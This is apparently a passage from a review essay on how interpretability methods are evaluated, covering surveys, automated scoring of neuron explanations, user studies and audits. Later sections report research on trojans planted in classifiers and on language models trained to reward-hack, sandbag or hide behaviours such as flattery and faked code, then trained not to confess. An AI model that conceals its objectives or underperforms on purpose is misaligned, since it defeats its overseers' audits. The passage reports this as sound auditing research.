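Räuker and colleagues reviewed over 300 works and sorted them first by the part of the network that a method explains: weights, neurons, subnetworks or the representations in a layer. They kept the distinction between built-in and post-hoc methods as a secondary one, because engineers with a particular goal usually care more about how a technique acts on a network than about whether it does so during or after training.

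The survey leaves out input attribution and methods that treat the model as a black box. It describes methods for studying a model's insides as better suited to editing models by hand, reverse engineering what they have learned, and finding hidden knowledge that could contribute to deception, but it doesn't treat the excluded methods as less valuable for safety. Within this scope, the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods has little use, because a method that reads activations or weights can't be fully model-agnostic.

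Räuker and colleagues also added a list of hazards to their categories. One is the "frivolous" neuron, which the network doesn't need, so its apparent role may mean nothing. The list is useful because the explainable-AI categories describe what a method produces but not how it is likely to fail. Their scheme also separates related methods, a drawback they acknowledge. For example, techniques that help a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones appear under both weights and neurons.

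Bereska and Gavves arranged four approaches by how far they reach into the model:

- *Behavioural* methods compare inputs with outputs.
- *Attributional* methods use gradients to trace an output back to parts of the input.
- *Concept-based* methods look for high-level concepts in a model's representations.
- *Mechanistic* methods try to work out the exact computation.

They compare the field's move along this list to psychology's shift from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. They keep the model-agnostic category as a feature of behavioural methods, which they consider practical for proprietary models but limited as causal explanations.

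They also distinguish top-down concept-based research, which starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for it in the model, from bottom-up mechanistic research, which starts with the model's components. However, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call mechanistic methods "top-down" in their survey, so the labels don't always mean the same thing.

Sharkey and colleagues made more use of the older distinctions. They describe three threads of research that became prominent at different times: trying to build interpretable models, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability, which investigates how a model solves a general class of problems. The distinction between built-in and post-hoc methods separates the first thread from the other two, and the distinction between local and global explanations separates the second from the third.

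Within mechanistic interpretability, they distinguish reverse engineering, which splits a network into parts and works out what each does, from concept-based work, which starts with a list of concepts and looks for parts that match. They argue that reverse engineering is necessary because models often solve problems in ways people wouldn't think of. One small model learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing, and researchers only understood this afterwards. A search for the "carry the one" method that people use would have missed it.

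The most recent review, by Barez and colleagues, sorts methods mainly by the strength of the evidence they provide. The order runs from behavioural tests, which establish what a model does, through attribution and probing, which show where relevant information is, to interventions on the model's internals, which can show how it produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also compare the resources these methods need, because mechanistic analysis takes more computing power and far more of researchers' time. They recommend it where less demanding methods can't answer the question, for example to verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

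This arrangement suits safety work because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the evidence proves. Barez and colleagues also add the study of how mechanisms form during training, a stage that the older surveys mostly lacked. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had classified mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc, model-specific method, but that label no longer covers research on training or on weight-sparse models.

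The reviews sometimes disagree on where a method belongs. Bereska and Gavves cite the work behind LIME under behavioural methods because it needs only inputs and outputs, while Barez and colleagues list LIME under input attribution because it scores parts of the input. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who compares the two reviews' conclusions about "attribution" would be comparing different sets of methods.

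The distinction between local and global explanations deserved a bigger role in the latest review. Its table of methods compares their core ideas, strengths and limitations, but not how many cases an explanation covers. Yet Barez and colleagues report that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one token (a word or part of a word), and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Such a circuit is a local explanation. A safety team that treats it as an account of the model's general behaviour makes the mistake that Lipton warned about with saliency maps. Calling the explanation "mechanistic" doesn't prevent this mistake, especially when Sharkey and colleagues use the word for research on how models generalise.

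### What the reviews cite from the early critiques

The reviews also differ in how much they draw on the papers by Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Adebayo and colleagues. Räuker and colleagues mostly refer readers elsewhere for critiques of feature attribution, having put attribution to inputs outside their scope. When Bereska and Gavves mention the "fundamental limitations" of attribution in their comparison of approaches, they cite a 2024 paper by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, not the 2018 test with random weights. The reference lists of the two latest reviews differ more sharply:

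| Early paper | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Cited to show that interpretability research has diverse motivations and methods | Not cited |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Cited for the same point | Not cited |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Cited, but not in the history of the three threads | Cited for the finding that some attribution methods are insensitive to a model's parameters, and as part of an earlier debate that arguments about attention echo |

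The same concerns appear even where the earlier work isn't cited. Barez and colleagues share Lipton's complaint about inconsistent terms but cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it. They also call for more rigorous evaluation and propose a framework for it, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim did nine years earlier.

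## Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that most claims of interpretability rested on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in practice and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a type of model, such as lists of rules, interpretable and then looked for the best model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered these judgements reasonable but insufficient to settle harder comparisons, such as whether a model that uses only a few inputs is easier to interpret than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

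### When a system needs explaining

Some systems don't need an explanation. Mistakes in choosing online advertisements have no serious consequences, and engineers have studied aircraft collision avoidance so thoroughly that people trust it even though it isn't perfect.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the need for interpretability arises when people can't fully specify what they want from a system. They distinguished this *incompleteness* from uncertainty. Engineers unsure of a missile's location can calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be, but they can't do this for a requirement nobody has written down. Safety is one of the paper's cases, because nobody can list every possible failure. Another is a clinical system that aims to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation might help a doctor notice what the designers left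 out.

### Real tasks, simple tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels:

- *Application-grounded*: real people do a real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without a system's explanations, while researchers count their errors. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help.
- *Human-grounded*: real people do a simplified task. Researchers can recruit members of the public for this, so they can afford more participants.
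- *Functionally grounded*: nobody takes part. Researchers compute a proxy metric, such as the number of rules in a model, that stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The paper suggests three simplified tasks for the human-grounded level, illustrated here with the two-neuron lender. In a *forced choice*, a person sees two explanations of why the lender approved Rosa and picks the better one. In *forward simulation*, the person gets an explanation and a new case, and predicts the model's output. If the explanation is that the lender approves anyone whose income is more than 2.4 times their number of late payments, the person should predict approval for an applicant with an income of 5 and two late payments. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person says what would have to change for the model to decide differently. To be approved, Karl, who has an income of 4 and two late payments,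 would need an income above 4.8 or one fewer late payment.

A forced choice between explanations measures only their plausibility, because nothing in the task depends on how the model works. A pleasant but false explanation is less likely to pass a forward simulation test, because people's predictions are checked against the model's actual output. The test still needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, because people can often guess the output without them.

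Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the evaluation should match the claim, so researchers who claim their explanations help doctors catch errors should test them on doctors. They considered a proxy most appropriate after experiments with people have validated it, but allowed exceptions for methods at an early stage and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

### Language models as explainers and judges

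Forward simulation became the basis of *automated interpretability*, in which language models both write explanations and test them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

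1. *Explain.* The researchers run 50,000 texts through the model and give GPT-4 the 20 that activate a neuron most, along with the activations. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 then receives only this explanation and some text, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
3. *Correlate.* The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

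With a for the true activation on a token, s for the simulated one and bars for averages over all the tokens, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Scale doesn't matter, so a simulator that always predicts double the true activation also scores 1. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random texts might not activate them. Bills and colleagues therefore often used a mixture of random texts and texts that activated the neuron strongly.

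More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the project. Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took too much compute to run everywhere, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

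However, a good correlation doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that reads "2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten texts, five of them random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

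Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and separately collected words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the words that fitted, and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated it. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a mention of Wednesday but not of Thursday. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between their own measure of accuracy and GPT-4's score. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 300 explanations had similar scores. The error rates are more damaging, because these were the best explanations available.

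### Detection and fuzzing

SAEs made cost a bigger problem, because one SAE can have millions of latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the prediction of exact activations with yes-or-no judgements. In *detection*, a language model reads an explanation and a passage and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the language model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

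Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents, describes the fuzzing score on its *eleuther_fuzz* page as the average of two rates: how often the judge answers yes when the latent is active and how often it answers no when the latent is inactive. A judge that answers yes in 80% of the active cases and no in 70% of the inactive ones scores 0.75, while one that always answers yes scores 0.5.

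Detection and fuzzing scores reveal different mistakes. If a latent responds to the word "return" only in financial news, the explanation "the word 'return'" may do well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token. It will do worse on detection if the test includes passages about returning home. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with an open model, Llama 70b, would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

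These scores all concern the texts that activate a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They proposed a separate score for such effects and found that latents with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on it.

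### What is lost when a language model replaces the person

In the 2017 scheme, forward simulation is human-grounded. If a language model replaces the person, the test becomes functionally grounded, and its score is a proxy that needs validation.

Researchers have done some of this work. Bills and colleagues checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well explanations of 81 latents fitted 700 passages. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In a small blind test, *RouterInterp* (2026) found that a language model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

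These checks show that people and language models largely agree on whether a description fits a piece of text, but not that reading high-scoring descriptions helps people predict the model, which is what forward simulation was designed to measure. Human ratings can also miss the same errors as automated scores. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises crowd-sourced studies for showing people mainly the texts or images that activate a neuron most. Such a study can show that a description fits those inputs, but not that the neuron fails to respond to many others that fit the description equally well.

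Human and automated tests match most closely on a task that Doshi-Velez and Kim gave as an example of forward simulation. In the original version, people looked for a word that didn't belong among the words a model had grouped into a topic. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapted it to SAEs by asking for the one passage in five that did not activate a latent. People were right 65% of the time across 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a language model's on the same task. This is good validation of the automated test, but the test involves no written explanation and measures whether a latent's passages have something recognisable in common.

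A language model may also be better at using explanations than the people it replaces. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, the automated pipeline beat human participants at both writing explanations and predicting activations from them. A high score then means that a capable language model can use the explanation, though a person might not be able to.

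More seriously, the language model may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The explanations made only a small difference. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Predictions were equally accurate with either method, probably because the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves.

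An earlier protocol tried to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues defeated it by designing an explanation that named the original class but gave no information about how the classifier worked. This explanation beat every real method because it revealed what each label stood for. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing more cases where the classifier is wrong, since a language model that solves the task itself will often fail to predict those errors.

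Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found shortcuts in the test data for latents as well. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests used 17-token passages centered on the strongest activation, so it usually fell on the ninth token. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979 on tests of 500 latents, while the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838. The stored data doesn't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. On the benchmark from Bills and colleagues, which lists the strongly activating texts first, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

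The language models may not have been using these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the ninth-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also built tests from ordinary text cut at random points. On these, an open language model scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So explanations carry information, but a score of 0.84 means little without the score of a rule that ignores the explanation. Comparisons between SAEs need the same caution, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. SAEs trained on random networks can also score well.

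Researchers had applied automated simulation directly to safety before most of these problems were discovered. *ALMANACS* (2023) used a language model to predict another model's behaviour in scenarios about ethics and advanced AI. On average, none of the four explanation methods it tested led to better predictions than a control without explanations. The benchmark was meant to complement human evaluation.

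### How often researchers test explanations on people

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They give the period as 2023 to 2024, but their results also include ICLR 2025. They count research on model internals as explainable AI. Concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders, were the main topic of 31% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability of 19%. The two groups may overlap.

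| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |
| Simulate a user study | 4% |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced these figures by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. A sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70% to 96%. The check also covered little more than one answer per question on average, so it can't establish the accuracy of the 11% for user studies. The questions were about what papers claimed, so the 56% includes faithfulness tests of any quality.

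The broad conclusion is still believable, because a different method gave an even lower figure. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers and identified 128 (0.7%) that reported a study with people. They searched far more widely and used keywords to find the human studies, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that such studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they left out.

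They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. To check whether explanations were correct, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, 35% used a quantitative metric and 12% ran a user study. Almost a quarter did no check. Yet 76% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, while 44% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Some of these people must have lacked good grounds for thinking their explanations were right. The sample is small, though, and people who like such methods may have been more willing to answer. Only four respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey is weak evidence about practice in that field.

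Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers treat each automated metric as a hypothesis and test whether it predicts people's performance on a particular task. This is essentially the 2017 condition on proxies. They exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding, so research that promises to make AI safer doesn't qualify. The exemption fits the other condition, that an evaluation should match its claim.

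### Five dimensions for mechanistic interpretability

Barez and colleagues proposed a common framework in 2026 because researchers were judging similar tools by incompatible measures. For example, people use both SAEs and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a model's activations) to change a model's behaviour. But they usually judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, and steering vectors by how much the behaviour changes. The framework has five dimensions, which fall on the 2017 scale as follows:

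| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a test | Place on the 2017 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Compare each component's score with the effect of ablating it | Functionally grounded |
| Completeness | How much of a behaviour the identified components account for | Replace activations with an SAE's reconstruction and see how much performance remains | Functionally grounded |
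| Stability | Whether a finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Retrain an SAE from a different random start | Functionally grounded |
| Causal validity | Whether components are necessary, sufficient and specific to a behaviour | Ablate the components, then ablate everything else instead | Functionally grounded |
| Human interpretability | Whether explanations help people understand and use the model | Have people predict outputs with and without an explanation | Human-grounded, or application-grounded if experts work on real problems |

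The causal measures are necessity, the share of performance lost when researchers ablate a component, and sufficiency, the share that remains when they ablate everything else. In the lender's network, ablating neuron A lowers Rosa's score from 6 to 0, and ablating neuron B leaves it at 6. Neuron A therefore gets a 1 on both measures, though only for applicants like her.

The main measure of human interpretability is forward simulation with the control group built in:

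utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

If people correctly predict 70% of a model's outputs with an explanation and 60% without it, the explanation's utility is 0.1. A second measure is the same difference in the share of the model's errors that people fix.

Four of the five dimensions don't involve people, but this doesn't necessarily break the 2017 rule about proxies. A claim that a component causes a behaviour is about the model, so an intervention tests it directly and human opinion would add nothing. The rule does apply when researchers treat a good result on these four dimensions as a sign that an explanation will be useful. The framework calls for reporting all five dimensions, but not for checking whether the first four predict the fifth.

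The framework also demands less human evaluation than its formulas suggest. For SAEs, the human-interpretability test that Barez and colleagues prioritise checks whether different annotators, including language models, describe a latent consistently. But annotators can agree on a wrong description, especially if they have all seen the same strongly activating texts. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective, and that their framework doesn't remove this bottleneck.

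The measure based on fixing errors comes closest to an application-grounded test, if the errors are real and the participants are the people who would normally fix them. For safety, a comparable test is an audit in which investigators look for an objective that someone has trained into a model and hidden from them.

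## Whether explanations help with a real task

The strictest way to test an explanation is to give someone a task with a known answer and see whether the explanation helps them get it right.

### Predicting a model's output

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed prediction tasks of this kind in 2017. Some early studies asked people to predict the model's output for the same cases that the explanations covered, so the explanations often revealed the answer. LIME's explanations, for instance, include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test without this flaw.

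The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of two classifiers. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases along with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of a case, first without and then with an explanation of its original output. The model was wrong on half of the original cases, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answers.

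Before they saw any explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time on reviews and 71% of the time on incomes. LIME, one of the five explanation methods, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Another, which compares each case with a typical example, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). No other effect clearly differed from zero.

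Even these two successes are modest evidence. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so they could expect about one false positive if no method worked. Students also answered the same questions twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that some of the other methods may help too.

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. A combination of four methods was among the best rated, but it didn't clearly improve the students' accuracy. Researchers who only ask people whether they like an explanation therefore learn little about whether it helps.

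### Judging whether a model is sound

People who use explanations often want to know whether a model has a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw dog pictures along with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

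One faulty model relied on a spurious signal, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In an earlier test of a similar fault, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and the heat maps highlighted the backgrounds. In the user study, participants using two of the heat-map methods gave the spurious model a median rating of 2 and a sound model a 4. With the third method, both models got a 3. Many participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong places, but some still recommended the spurious model. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

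These participants knew what dogs look like, and a background is easy to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when people don't know what to look for. They randomly assigned 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to receive either a warning about possible spurious signals or no warning. They also included a control condition without explanations. The table gives the median ratings.

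| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked for unknown signals. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating one point below the sound one, while people with no explanation gave both models the same median rating. This suggests that explanations helped slightly, but a rating of 3 isn't a rejection, and one-point differences among 200 people spread over 16 conditions are weak evidence.

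Explanations can also raise false alarms. In models that estimate age from X-rays of hands, heat maps tended to highlight a hospital's tag on the image even when a model didn't use the tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the person with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious model. For each kind of spurious signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. So the explanations contained information that people often couldn't see. However, the classifier had been trained on explanations of models with the same fault, and someone looking for an unknown fault has no such examples.

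### Finding planted trojans

Safety researchers adopted planted faults as a test because they know the answer in advance. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a particular trigger cause a particular wrong output. For example, the classifier labeled any picture with a smiley-face sticker as a bullfrog, and often labeled pictures that happened to contain a fork as cicadas. Ordinary test data won't reveal a trojan unless it happens to contain the trigger, and the same is true of many failures that worry safety researchers.

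Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature-attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, an advantage a real investigator wouldn't have. They measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the classifier.

They then tested nine methods that create images from scratch to provoke the wrong output. They surveyed 1,000 people: 100 saw images from each method, and another 100 saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods helped, but participants still chose correctly less than half the time. Participants who saw all nine sets of images did slightly better than those who saw the best single method's, though the difference could be chance. No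 method worked in general for trojans triggered by an overall visual style, such as wood grain.

Images that activated internal neurons were less useful than images that activated the output neuron for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually recognise a trigger, and that images for individual neurons add distractions. This is a problem for attempts to understand a model's overall behaviour one neuron at a time. They also warn that planted trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

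### Auditing language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then searched for the objective, in an exercise called an auditing game, and three found it. In another auditing game that year, teams that could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly in tests.

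Such games need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, and for half of them this training also penalised confessions directly.

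The investigator could always chat with the model. The researchers added one tool at a time and ran each audit 16 times. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
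| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internals were less useful than the best text-based ones. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had been penalised for confessing, they lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any type of model.

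An SAE did help in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. It raised the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 by showing latents related to AI governance, which prompted the investigator to ask about specific policies. But two of the text-based tools raised successes to 15 in 16.

An audit can fail even when the explanation is correct. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE identified latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". Investigators may also use a tool too little or follow false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour.

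A more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools. The results also come from one base model with behaviours that the researchers deliberately trained into it, which may be easier to find than behaviours that emerge on their own. These limits apply to the text-based tools too. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, so the success of text-based methods on easier models does not show that they would expose a model that hides its behaviour well.

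If companies use such investigators to audit new models, the investigator is the real user, so this is close to an application-grounded test even though no person takes part.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Even if a tool helps with a task, a simpler method may help more. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One task was to detect whether a passage contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the other was to steer the model into including the concept in its answers.

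Perhaps the simplest method they tested is the difference in means. For each concept, the researchers collected 72 passages with it and 72 without it, and computed

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

To detect the concept in a new activation h, they took the dot product h · w. To steer, they replaced h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. An SAE latent also gives directions for detection and steering, but the SAE learns them without labelled examples.

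The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into every sentence and neglecting the answer.

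| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
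| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

In the two SAE rows, choosing latents by their performance on labelled passages raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that poor labels caused much of the trouble with detection. The same change didn't improve steering. The detection task was also rather easy, since counting words did about as well as the better SAE method. The steering results are therefore the more serious problem for SAEs, although most of the other methods that change activations also did badly.

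Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had understated how well SAEs can steer. When they selected and labelled latents with their own supervised procedure, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA. This is a large improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results. Using a supervised procedure also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they learn without labels.

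According to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a sceptical commentary in AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind reported that its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In March 2025 DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving SAEs lower priority.

SAEs have had some successes in narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which SAEs offered the best available trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code and preserving its other abilities. But Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that SAEs aren't yet reliable enough for debugging, because the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and it often causes unintended changes in behaviour.

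Comparisons such as AxBench are incomplete tests of SAEs because they start with a concept someone has already named. SAEs are meant in large part to find problems nobody has thought of, for which nobody can write a prompt or collect labelled passages. AuditBench tests this ability better because the investigator doesn't know what to look for, but SAEs added little there too.

### Pragmatic, ambitious and actionable research

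Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these results. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the field, including a pragmatic one and an ambitious one.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach in which researchers work on specific problems, rather than only reverse-engineering models, and measure progress on "proxy tasks" that give quick feedback. For example, finding a planted behaviour could stand in for finding a real one. The approach depends on whether success on the proxy carries over to the real problem, which was also Doshi-Velez and Kim's concern about proxy metrics. AuditBench gives reason for caution, because several tools that helped on the easier models were useless or harmful on the harder ones.

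The ambitious approach aims to understand completely how a model works. Leo Gao, who led the research on weight-sparse transformers, defended this aim in 2025. If it succeeded, researchers could in principle look for dangers that nobody had anticipated when designing proxy tasks. But tests of usefulness are a poor way to measure progress toward this aim, since a partial understanding may have no practical value until it is nearly complete. Supporters need other evidence, such as circuits that stay small as models grow.

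Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging research by whether its findings lead people to take actions they wouldn't otherwise have taken, for goals outside interpretability itself. They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action works. For methods that change a model's output, they recommend four checks:

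- The method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and finetuning, as well as other interpretability methods.
- Intervening on the components it identifies has the predicted effect.
- The finding holds for other inputs, training runs and models.
- The intervention leaves unrelated behaviour alone.

For explanations that people use directly, the criteria also include tests of whether users make better decisions, understand the explanation and get consistent results. Unlike the 2017 scheme, they include a comparison with methods that involve no interpretation. That comparison matters most in AxBench, where SAEs perform respectably against most other steering methods but poorly against prompting.

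Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of useful results partly on incentives. Reviewers accept papers for new methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable. Many methods also need a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for the powerful models that most concern safety researchers.

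### The case for basic science

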